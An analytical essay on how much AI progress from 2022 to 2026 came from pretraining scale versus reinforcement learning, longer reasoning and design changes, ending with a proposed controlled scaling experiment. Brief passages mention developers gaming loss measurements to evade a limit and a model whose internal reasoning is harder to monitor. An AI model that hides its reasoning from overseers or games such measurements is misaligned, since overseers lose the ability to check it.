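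The figures for released models only weakly support 机器之心's description of the curve as turning sharply downwards in 2026. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by 0.063 in 37 months, or about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, it fell at about 0.031 a year if Fable 5.2 dates from September, as 机器之心 writes, or 0.022 a year if it dates from Anthropic's announcement in November. The acceleration is clearer in the unreleased models. From Mythos Preview to the November internal model, the loss fell at about 0.043 a year, roughly double the rate before April. Some of the drop from 0.279 to 0.250 may also have come in the first months of 2026, which would make the whole year look steeper.

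METR reached a similar view after Kaplan's post. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change was less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks this is partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat. The sudden change in OpenAI's loss is therefore a poor guide to the whole industry.

Nobody can tell from these numbers which company has the better base model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Units alone could account for a gap this large. If tokens average four characters, a loss of 0.90 per token equals 0.225 per character.

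Percentage changes in loss don't depend on the units, as long as one unit is a fixed multiple of the other. From March 2023 to November 2026, the loss of the released models fell by 24% at Anthropic, starting from Claude 1, and by 16% at OpenAI, starting from GPT-4. These percentages still can't be used to rank the two companies, because some kinds of text have a higher irreducible loss, which leaves less room for improvement, and because Claude 1 may have been further from the best achievable loss than GPT-4 was.

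### Whether the measurements could be misleading

Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer. The tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and the one introduced with GPT-4o had about 200,000. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token.

If the newer tokenizer needed 3% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.877 under the old one, an improvement on GPT-4 of about 0.03 rather than less than 0.01. Failing to correct for the change would therefore have hidden progress in 2024 and made the later break look sharper, but it could not have produced the fall in 2026. A tokenizer change alone would lower the loss from 0.876 to 0.761 only if the new tokenizer split OpenAI's code into 15% more tokens. Developers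 have little reason to adopt such a tokenizer, because more tokens make a model slower and more expensive to run.

OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data. If the test contained 100,000 tokens and the loss on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 2, the average would have a standard error of about 0.006. The true error might be several times larger because tokens in the same file resemble one another. But every model read the same code, so much of the error cancels in comparisons between models. Noise of this size makes the difference between GPT-4o and o3 meaningless, but it is far too small to explain a drop of 0.115.

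A more serious weakness of a small test is that it may not be representative. Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's graph was an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out. Ord objected, among other things, that newer models train with more emphasis on code, so a test made of code exaggerates how much they have improved in general.

The best answer so far is Ivanov's forum post of November 2026, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Ivanov measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open reasoning models, which were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He tested each on three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), all newer than anything the models had trained on, and adjusted the losses so that they didn't depend on the tokenizer. Models that predicted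 one mixture well nearly always predicted the others well too, and loss predicted a model's general capability about equally well on all three.

That makes it unlikely that OpenAI's models improved only on code, but it is weaker evidence about the size of the improvement. Each of Ivanov's mixtures combined three datasets, and losses on individual datasets did not always agree as closely. OpenAI's test came from a single codebase. A company's models could also improve faster on code than on prose for a year, even if losses on the two are usually correlated across models.

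Leakage is harder to rule out. A newer model may have trained on later versions of OpenAI's software, or on public code that shares its style and libraries. That would give it an advantage over older models on the test, even if its training data did not include the held-out files themselves. Ivanov's results and the fixed test set don't settle this, because Ivanov did not have OpenAI's models or its code.

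According to 机器之心, Kaplan warned that a developer could make a model's loss look worse without weakening the finished product, either by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or by training partly on a different objective. Kaplan was describing how companies might evade a limit, but the same choices could distort an honest comparison of OpenAI's older and newer base models if OpenAI finished training them differently.

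These objections leave doubt about how steep OpenAI's curve is, but much less about its direction. Anthropic used different data and units, and its loss also reached new lows throughout 2026. Pretraining could have stalled only if both companies made errors in the same direction, in measurements that their own researchers use to plan expensive runs.

### Why the capability indices show no break

Techkoll reports that METR found no break in trend in 2026 in either the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or METR's own index, the MCI. One might expect overall test scores to have accelerated if base models improved so quickly that year.

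Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested an explanation on December 5. Models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how much they gain from writing many tokens before they answer. Models can write at length on the benchmarks behind ECI and MCI, so progress of either kind raises the score. Between 2023 and 2025, the scores of OpenAI's models could have risen mostly because the models made better use of long answers, while the loss hardly moved. In 2026, lower loss could have accounted for more of the rise. Together, these gains could produce a fairly straight line, even though the loss alone bends sharply.

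METR offered this as a possible explanation in a research note, which gets less review than its reports. The explanation requires progress from longer answers to have slowed at about the time that progress in pretraining sped up. That would be something of a coincidence, though less of one if OpenAI had moved researchers and chips from the first to the second. A simpler possibility is that the break in the loss is exaggerated, for the reasons already given, and that the indices are closer to the truth.

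However, an index averages many tests, so one new ability, even an important one, may barely move it. OpenAI's models, for example, began to solve open mathematics problems while both indices stayed on trend. The indices are therefore limited evidence on the $100 billion question, which is about new kinds of task.

### What lowered the loss

Neither company published the training compute behind each point on its curve, so outsiders have to infer what lowered the loss.

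In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) argues that public information largely explains OpenAI's break, and that new research and larger runs both contributed. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it produced a model internally named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw thinks OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research all at once, and then used chips it had acquired in the meantime for several larger runs.

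gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, while outsiders usually estimate that the largest pretraining runs take three to four months. That is enough time for at least one further run, or more if they overlapped. gw treats further pretraining as the default explanation but does not insist that it is true, and criticizes METR for leaving it out of its report.

On this account, the fall in loss in 2026 was partly a one-time gain. A company can lower the loss quickly when it first applies a backlog of research or a store of unused chips, but both run out. If so, it would be a mistake to extend METR's steeper line for several years. The account also doesn't establish how much of the fall came from research and how much from chips.

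The scaling formulas can show how much compute the fall in loss would have needed if nothing else had changed. The answer depends on the irreducible loss of OpenAI's test, which outsiders don't know. The next table uses several assumed values for it, along with the exponent of 0.155 from the original Chinchilla fit. That fit used general text, and the exponent may differ for code.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Compute needed to go from 0.876 to 0.761 | Compute needed to go from 0.732 to 0.69 |
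|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 11 times | 4 times |
| 0.6 | 32 times | 12 times |
| 0.7 | 930 times | impossible |

The first step is from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. In Nesov's estimates, the largest training system of 2026 is about ten times as fast as that of 2024. The graph is compatible with several values of the irreducible loss. If it is 0.5 or less, scale could have produced nearly all of the fall in loss. At 0.6, a tenfold increase in compute could have produced about 70% of the fall, and at 0.7 a little under half, with the rest coming from better data and design.

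The last column applies to the $100 billion run. If OpenAI's internal model took 10²⁷ FLOP, which is only a guess, the bought hardware would provide 10 times as much compute and the rented run 70 times as much. With an irreducible loss of 0.5, either would reach the middle of Pachocki's window with an unchanged recipe. At 0.6, the bought hardware would fall slightly short, but the rented run would still succeed. Pachocki must believe that the irreducible loss is below 0.68, since he expects models to get there. If he is also right about what happens at that level, then based on the table, pure scaling could plausibly produce at least one more capability jump.

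Anthropic's figures suggest a larger role for better methods. 机器之心 reports Kaplan as saying that algorithmic progress has been so fast that it accounts for most of the growth in capability, and that loss now indicates a model's ability far better than training compute does. His judgement carries weight because he can see the compute figures.

A rough check supports him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reported cost suggests that its training used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Opus 5.5 was among the many 2026 models that McCandlish put below 10²⁶, it used at most five times as much. With the same exponent, five times the compute removes about 22% of the reducible loss. The total loss actually fell by 13%, from 0.279 to 0.243. Compute alone could explain that only if more than half of the earlier model's loss was reducible, but the Chinchilla formula gives a share of about an eighth for Chinchilla itself. Better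 data or design probably caused much of the fall, unless Anthropic's test text is unusually predictable.

Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from unglamorous decisions, such as how much code to include in the training data. Including more code could noticeably lower the loss on a test set of code without a larger model or a longer training run.

Pachocki's expectations rest on more than size. He thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, and Lorica says he expects AI systems to contribute to the discoveries. If OpenAI's next models reach 0.70 with the help of new training algorithms, the curve will look the same as if the company had only bought more chips.

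## How much recent progress came from something other than scale

While loss was falling, language models gained abilities that no model of 2022 had. In 2022, PaLM could solve 58% of a set of school mathematics problems. OpenAI's announcement of a new model, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes a result in number theory. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and GPT-6 Astra then helped lower it to 186.

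The model can also operate a computer through its screen, filling in forms and running specialist software. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, it scored 99.9%. The next best model in OpenAI's comparison, Claude Opus 5, scored 30.2%, though OpenAI changed two settings of the test for its own model.

METR tracks progress with the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR later found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. METR then built harder tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours, with a doubling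 time of about 3.6 months. Most of the tasks are software work, so the figures may not apply to other jobs.

OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but doesn't say how much each contributed. Outsiders who want to know what scale contributed have to look for models that differ in only one respect.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan's December post contains the nearest thing to a natural experiment. It gives some models' pretraining losses along with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index. 机器之心 lists the figures:

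| Model | Loss of the base model | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while loss hardly moved. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's three Sonnet models gained 10.5 points with no change in loss. A larger pretraining run would have lowered the loss, so something else caused these gains.

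The pattern continued in 2026, though less starkly. In August, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which had a loss of 0.248. It also had an unreleased model with a much better loss of 0.238, but that model scored only 1.2 points higher than Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 followed in September and beat the unreleased model by 1.6 points, despite having a worse base model. The unreleased model may have had less post-training.

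Kaplan chose these comparisons to argue that a limit on pretraining loss would stop weaker models and let stronger ones through, so they favor his case. They show that post-training can add a lot to a fixed base model, but not that better base models add little. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, and OpenAI never released a reasoning version of GPT-4.5, so nobody outside the company knows how it would have scored with o3's training.

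The table doesn't give a constant rate for converting loss into ability. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the score rose by 10 points as loss fell by 0.028. At that rate, the drop of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points even without better post-training, but the score rose by only 27, to 176.4. Either the same drop in loss adds different amounts to the score at different levels, or part of GPT-4.5's advantage came from its newer post-training.

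### What reinforcement learning adds to a base model

For reinforcement learning, developers need tasks that a program can grade, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of 20 will succeed about three times in 64 attempts. Training then makes the choices in the successful attempts more probable and the choices in the failed ones less probable. Over many thousands of problems, this strengthens generally useful habits, such as checking a result or dropping an approach that isn't working. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of training environments of this kind.

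Much of the gain comes from teaching the model to use long reasoning well. A transformer does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so a model that has to answer immediately can do very little computation first. If it writes out intermediate steps, every token adds another pass through the network, and the model can read earlier results back from its own text. PaLM already benefited from worked steps in 2022. But a model that hasn't been trained to reason at length tends to repeat its mistakes or lose track in a long solution, so extra length soon stops helping.

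A better base model should make reinforcement learning more effective, because the model can only learn from attempts that succeed. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 64 has less than a 1% chance of containing a success. If it solves the problem once in 100 attempts, the chance is almost half. A modest improvement in pretraining could therefore make a whole class of problems learnable with the same post-training. This is one way pure scaling could turn a small drop in loss into a jump in capability. However, developers have cheaper ways to get more successes, such as starting with easier problems, giving hints, or showing the model a stronger model's solutions.

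Anthropic's latest models allow a rough check. According to 机器之心, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 went through post-training in the same batch. Fable 5.2's loss was 0.006 lower and its score was 2 points higher. If each 0.006 drop in loss added 2 points, the drop from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 5.5 would account for 12 of the 37 points between them, or about a third. A two-point difference between two models is a weak basis for an estimate, and the true share could easily be half or a tenth.

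People who follow the field closely disagree about how far post-training can go without better base models. Pachocki thinks other methods mostly harness what pretraining supplies, which implies that the base model sets the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) write in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that it is unclear how much future progress in post-training depends on better pretraining. They find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Neither side has published an experiment that would settle the question.

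The jump to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how little outsiders can learn from one release about what caused its gains. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research and kept the details secret. The article lists more training compute as another likely factor and quotes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic had enlarged or improved pretraining. Anthropic's loss figures have since confirmed that the base model was better than earlier ones, but either a larger training run or a better recipe would have that effect.

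### Who pays for longer reasoning

A company trains a model once but pays for reasoning every time someone uses it. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord tried to separate the gains from reinforcement learning at a fixed answer length from the gains from longer answers. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. On each test, the newer model's score rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote. Ord used this trend to estimate what the newer model would have scored with answers as short as the older model's.

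| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Further gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the first test, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's, so they cost about 30 times as much. An earlier analysis by Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI attributed about half of the gains to each source. Their baseline without extra reasoning was the newer model with its thinking switched off, but Ord points out, as they had, that its answers were still about twice as long as the older model's.

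Ord's split is useful for working out costs but can mislead about causes. The older model could not have used 30 times as many tokens productively, so the gain from longer reasoning also depended on reinforcement learning. Neither part of the gain came from a larger pretraining run. The split is also based on one pair of models and three tests of mathematics and science, and a straight-line trend cannot continue indefinitely on a test with a maximum score of 100%.

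Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* disputes the wider conclusion that recent progress depends on ever more expensive answers. A model may use more compute because it does longer tasks, or because it costs more relative to a person doing the same task. A model that uses twice as many tokens on a job that takes a person twice as long is no less competitive with human labor. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, except for results such as gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably relied on spending much more per problem.

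This objection doesn't apply to Ord's three tests, because the problems stayed the same while the answers grew longer. It does count against extending the tests to the rise in time horizons, where the tasks grew longer too. Redwood Research drew its graphs with invented data to explain the distinction, so the graphs can't show which kind of cost increase dominated. A direct test would compare growth in cost per task with growth in task length.

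Epoch AI adds that the burden may not last, because the price of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. For example, once a large model can produce good reasoning, a developer can train a smaller model to imitate it.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra also suggest that its gains did not come mostly from longer answers. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scored 72.6% in roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% in 75 minutes. On ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, the success rate rose from 30.3% to 42.4% with substantially fewer tokens. Either better pretraining or reinforcement learning that rewards short solutions would explain these results.

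A customer could spend the same money on a larger model or on longer reasoning. At the idealized prices worked out earlier, a 10,000-token answer from the model that a rented $100 billion run would produce costs about 67 cents. For 75 cents, a model trained at the same ratio with 10²⁶ FLOP could write 300,000 tokens, 30 times as many. Ord's figures suggest that the longer answer would be difficult to beat on hard mathematics, but the larger model would probably win on factual knowledge, where GPT-4.5 did much better than the small reasoning model o3-mini.

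### The acceleration of 2024

If reasoning models brought a new source of progress, overall progress should have sped up when they arrived. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year after that. Growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024. OpenAI's loss was almost flat at the time, so a surge in pretraining is an unlikely cause. The timing doesn't fit reasoning models perfectly either, because OpenAI released the first one, a preview of o1, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break in the index. But there are so few leading models that the estimated date could be off by several months.

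Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the explanation more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well they predicted the rest. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, best predicted the capability index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

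A fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Models get only five tries to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. A better base model should help on these tasks too, so the lack of acceleration fits the view that post-training caused the acceleration elsewhere. This support is weak because the WeirdML record includes only about a year of models from before the change.

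The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress may have sped up less on tasks without such checks. Epoch AI also says that its division into two groups is not clean, because within the same few months companies expanded reinforcement learning, let models write more before answering and used more compute on each answer.

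In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread, nostalgebraist breaks the record down by company and finds the 2024 acceleration in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Progress in Anthropic's models accelerated in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. People have credited this to AI agents that help with AI research, but nostalgebraist suspects it was the same one-time benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year or more later.

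The suggestion explains why the frontier as a whole did not speed up twice. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the top score in Epoch AI's list rose from 150 to 162.5, still about 15 points a year. But Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. Its models' loss also fell considerably between then and April 2026, so better pretraining could have caused some or all of its later acceleration.

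### Ivanov's estimate for open models

Ivanov put a number on the contribution from outside pretraining. For the 19 open reasoning models whose losses he measured, he fitted

ECI = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

where ECI is Epoch AI's capability index. The coefficient c is the number of points that models gain per year when loss stays the same. Ivanov found 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0, and the formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era. Dividing the two gives 52%, with an interval of 35 to 75%. Ability at fixed loss therefore rose about half as fast as the frontier of open models.

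The result changed little when Ivanov measured loss on different kinds of text. Restricting the data to one laboratory could change it more, but 52% stayed within the margin of error.

Whatever improved over time without lowering the loss counts towards the 52%. That includes better reinforcement learning and longer answers, but it could also include training on solutions written by stronger closed models. Developers of closed frontier models may gain less from such improvements because they have no stronger outside model to copy, or more because they have more compute for reinforcement learning. Ivanov says he is unsure whether the estimate applies to them. The estimate is also an average over 18 months, and the break that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's loss came partway through that period.

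All 19 models already reasoned before answering, so the estimate leaves out the large gain from the first switch to reasoning. From GPT-4o to o3, scores rose 22 points at equal loss in 11 months. That is more than three times Ivanov's yearly rate, although AECI and Epoch AI's index are not quite the same scale.

Scale doesn't account for all of the other half of the progress, because better data and design also lower the loss. Ho and colleagues estimated that scale contributed roughly two-thirds of the growth in effective compute from 2014 to 2023. If it produced the same share of the fall in loss, it would account for about a third of the progress of open reasoning models, or between a sixth and two-fifths across Ivanov's interval. If Kaplan is right that algorithmic progress has recently dominated, scale's share at Anthropic is even lower.

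### Changes inside pretraining

The most widespread change to the network itself is the mixture of experts. It replaces the two-layer network in each layer with many smaller networks, the experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The Chinese model Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion for each token. By the 6ND rule, training it takes about a thirtieth of the compute per token that a conventional model of the same total size would need. The conventional model would probably predict text better, but not by enough to justify thirty times the compute.

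In a mixture-of-experts model, "size" can mean the total number of parameters or the number used for each token. Multiplying the number of experts by ten raises the total but can leave the compute per token almost unchanged, while sending each token to more of the existing experts raises only the number used per token. The Chinchilla formula has only one variable for model size, N, so it does not distinguish between these changes.

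Developers have also changed the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters after each batch. Adam, the usual choice, scales the adjustment to each parameter according to that parameter's history. Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each matrix of parameters as a unit and evens out the adjustment across its different directions, so that a few patterns don't dominate the learning. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with a version of Muon. With Muon, however, some neurons receive very small updates early in training and never recover. A proposed replacement called Aurora corrects this, but its developers have tried it only on models with about a billion parameters. As with the earlier refinements to the transformer, an advantage at that size may grow, shrink or vanish in a model a thousand times larger.

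*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, changes to the core learning algorithm have cut the compute needed perhaps tenfold since 2018. Its author wrote it quickly, claims no expertise and relies largely on the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, so it is not independent of their evidence. Ho and colleagues estimate that the required compute halves every eight months, which would reduce it about 4,000-fold from 2018 to 2026. If both figures are roughly right, a factor of about 400 must have come from elsewhere, and better training data is the obvious candidate. Companies publish very little about their data, so outsiders cannot check this explanation.

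The most radical reported change is in GPT-6 Astra, which The Information reported has a looped design. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention one. In a looped transformer, the text passes through the same layers several times before the model chooses the next token, which makes the network deeper without adding parameters. Training a 100-billion-parameter model that ran all its layers four times would take about 24ND operations instead of 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, but storing the model would take no more memory.

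Looping would let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. A looped model might well behave like that, but so might any model with a better base model. Anthropic has seen a related change in its own models. The behavior is therefore weak evidence for The Information's report.

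### Whether this still counts as pure transformer scaling

A useful definition of transformer scaling has to include more than the 2017 design but still exclude some kinds of progress. If "transformer" meant only the 2017 design, hardly any leading model since PaLM would qualify, and the question would be about spending $100 billion on a model that nobody intends to build. But all progress since 2017 is transformer scaling if every network with attention counts as a transformer and every better dataset counts as more data, and then the claim about scaling can't be proven wrong.

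If the starting point is the best recipe of late 2026, and leading developers already use a looped mixture of experts trained with Muon, then making that model larger without changing its design is pure scaling. But those design changes don't count as pure scaling in an argument based on progress from 2022 to 2026, because they happened during those years. Citing GPT-6 Astra as proof that scale works credits size with the effects of several new methods.

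The returns to further scaling depend on the slope of the loss curve, or how quickly loss falls as compute grows. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, switching from recurrent networks to transformers changed that slope, but later refinements barely did. If looping is another such refinement, the Chinchilla exponents remain a reasonable guide to a $100 billion run. If looping makes loss fall faster with compute, the gains from pure scaling after 2026 could be larger than those exponents suggest. Comparing the losses of small and large versions of GPT-6 Astra would show which is true, but OpenAI has not published them.

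Keeping post-training fixed also has two possible meanings, since either the compute for reinforcement learning or the number of attempts at its tasks could be held constant. The rented run would produce a model about 26 times the size of one trained on 10²⁶ FLOP. With the same compute for reinforcement learning, the larger model could make only about a twenty-sixth as many attempts, and a disappointing result might be due more to the reduced practice than to the model's size. Keeping the number of attempts fixed is fairer, but the cost of reinforcement learning then grows with the model. A company that already spends heavily on that stage would have to spend part of the $100 billion on it.

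## What evidence would settle the question

OpenAI trained GPT-3 at eight sizes with nearly the same recipe, so those models remain the best evidence of the effect of size alone. Repeating that comparison at 2026 scale would come closest to showing whether another $100 billion of scaling could repeat the earlier gains.

### The decisive experiment

A developer would fix one training recipe in advance and use it to train models with 1, 10 and 100 times a starting amount of compute. Nesov estimates that the largest training system of 2026 could supply about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, so the biggest run would use about that much. The table assumes Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters and a price of $2 per H100-hour.

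| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 0.5 trillion | 10 trillion | $42 million |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 trillion | 32 trillion | $420 million |
| 3 × 10²⁷ | 5 trillion | 100 trillion | $4.2 billion |

The two smaller runs add only 11% to the cost of the largest, so a company that already planned to train the large model could afford the comparison. Freezing the recipe would be the greater sacrifice, because training, post-training and testing might take most of a year while competitors kept improving their methods.

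The text should come from the same mixture at every size. With 30 trillion good tokens, the largest run would make a little more than three passes over its text, and repetition does little harm up to about four. The recipe should include written rules for settings such as the learning rate. If engineers fix a fault during the largest run, they should rerun the smaller ones with the same fix.

Three runs can't test a scaling law by themselves. The usual formula, L = E + A · C^(−γ), has three unknowns, so it can exactly fit almost any three losses that fall by less each time. The developer should first fit it to a dozen or so cheaper runs, then give an outside body the predicted losses and their error ranges before the large runs start. Mark Chen said GPT-4.5 matched OpenAI's internal projection, and a forecast deposited beforehand would have let outsiders check his claim. Repeating the smallest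 run with different random starting points would show how much of any gap between forecast and result could be due to chance.

All three models should then get the same post-training, with the same tasks and the same number of attempts at each. The tasks should vary widely in difficulty, because if they all suited the smallest model, the largest would solve nearly all of them from the start and have little left to learn. Comparing only the base models would be simpler but could mislead. Zhang and colleagues found that base models with more compute sometimes scored lower than smaller ones, while the best scores after post-training rose with compute much more consistently.

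The models must also be compared using equal compute per task. The largest model has ten times the parameters of the smallest and does about ten times as many operations per token. With 10¹⁷ operations per task, the smallest could write 100,000 tokens and the largest 10,000. Testers should repeat the tests with larger budgets, because a small model that succeeds when it can write more already has the ability. In that case, scale would have reduced the compute needed to use the ability, which is useful but is not a capability jump.

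### What to measure

Loss is the easiest thing to measure well because the three models share a tokenizer. The test text should be newer than the training data and include several kinds of writing and code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test set for all the leading companies.

They also want auditors to read the training code and data, because a company can manipulate loss. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite loss on ordinary English but could still be extremely capable. A company eager to prove that scaling works might instead be tempted to lower its loss by training on text that closely resembles the test, and the same audit could catch that.

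Benchmarks need room for improvement, so the smallest model should score above chance but far below the maximum. Measuring time horizons requires tasks long enough to challenge the largest model. METR has already measured horizons of up to 27 hours, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Testing whether a larger model could do tasks that take people several weeks would require writing such tasks in advance and paying skilled people to do them for comparison.

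The most important measure is the number of tasks that no smaller model can do at all. Outsiders could list, say, 50 kinds of task in ten fields and try hard, over many attempts, to get the smallest model to do them. Even 100 failures wouldn't show that an ability is completely absent, because a model that succeeds 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row. A workable rule would be to count a task as new if the smallest model succeeds less than 5% of the time and the largest at least 80%.

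Supporters and sceptics would also have to agree beforehand on how many new kinds of task are enough. Suppose they decide that ten, spread over at least five fields, would be about as broad an advance as few-shot learning. If loss followed the forecast and the largest model did ten, the result would count as one capability jump from scale alone. Twenty would count as two jumps, the number needed to repeat the gains of 2017 to 2022.

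Fewer than three new kinds would count against scaling as a source of jumps, even if loss fell exactly as predicted. Three to nine would be inconclusive. A loss well above the forecast would also be inconclusive at first, because a software fault could cause it. If the developer found no fault and a second run gave the same loss, the scaling law would have failed.

### An example with invented numbers

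Every number in this table is invented. The last row shows the share of ordinary requests on which blinded judges prefer the larger model's answer to the smallest model's.

| Measure | 1× compute | 10× | 100× | Forecast for 100× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on fresh text | 1.840 | 1.797 | 1.772 | 1.763 to 1.775 |
| Hard benchmark | 40% | 49% | 57% | 58% |
| Time horizon | 20 hours | 32 hours | 55 hours | 50 hours |
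| New kinds of task, out of 50 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 10 or more (supporters), under 3 (sceptics) |
| Blind comparisons won | | 54% | 60% | none |

The loss is within the forecast range, so the scaling law's prediction held. The largest model does 12 new kinds of task, which counts as one capability jump from scale under the agreed rule.

Suppose instead that the largest model did only two new kinds of task, but its loss still followed the scaling law and its benchmark score and time horizon still rose about as much as expected. The sceptics would be right, because the model would mostly have improved at things the smallest one could already do. Loss, benchmarks and time horizons are therefore useful checks, but they can't settle the question without the count of new tasks.

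### Choosing a unit for the gains

A capability index might seem to avoid this argument over task lists, because it gives each model a single number. But "as large a gain as before" only has a clear meaning if a point represents the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI's index, which combines 37 benchmarks, can't guarantee this. It relates a model's score on each benchmark to its capability C by an S-shaped curve:

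score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With α = 1, a rise from 27% to 50% adds one unit of capability, and so does a rise from 73% to 88%. These gains are equal only because of the formula used. Another S-shaped curve might fit the same scores about as well and give different gaps between the models, while leaving their order almost unchanged.

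The starting point and size of the unit are conventions too. Epoch AI sets GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 165 doesn't mean a model is 10% more capable. Small differences may not be real. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, which is inside the error range of 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro.

Time horizons have a natural unit, but people can measure their growth in either hours or doublings. If the horizon grows from 1 hour to 4 and then to 16, the second gain is four times the first in hours but equal to it in doublings, so the same results can look like acceleration or steady progress.

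The alternative is a rule based on something people care about directly, such as the number of new kinds of task or the share of blind comparisons won. In the standard statistical model for blind comparisons, odds multiply. If model B wins 70% of comparisons with model A, and model C wins 70% with model B, then C should beat A with odds of 7/3 × 7/3, or about 84% of the time. This lets researchers compare the size of the improvement between different pairs of models, as long as the judges and requests stay the same.

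Both rules are reasonable, but they can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose judges preferred GPT-3 to GPT-2 in 90% of comparisons, another invented number. The largest model in the example wins only 60%, so the preference rule shows a much smaller gain than from GPT-2 to GPT-3, even though the same model has made a capability jump by the task rule. The preference gain is probably small because the smallest model already answers most ordinary requests well, leaving little room for improvement.

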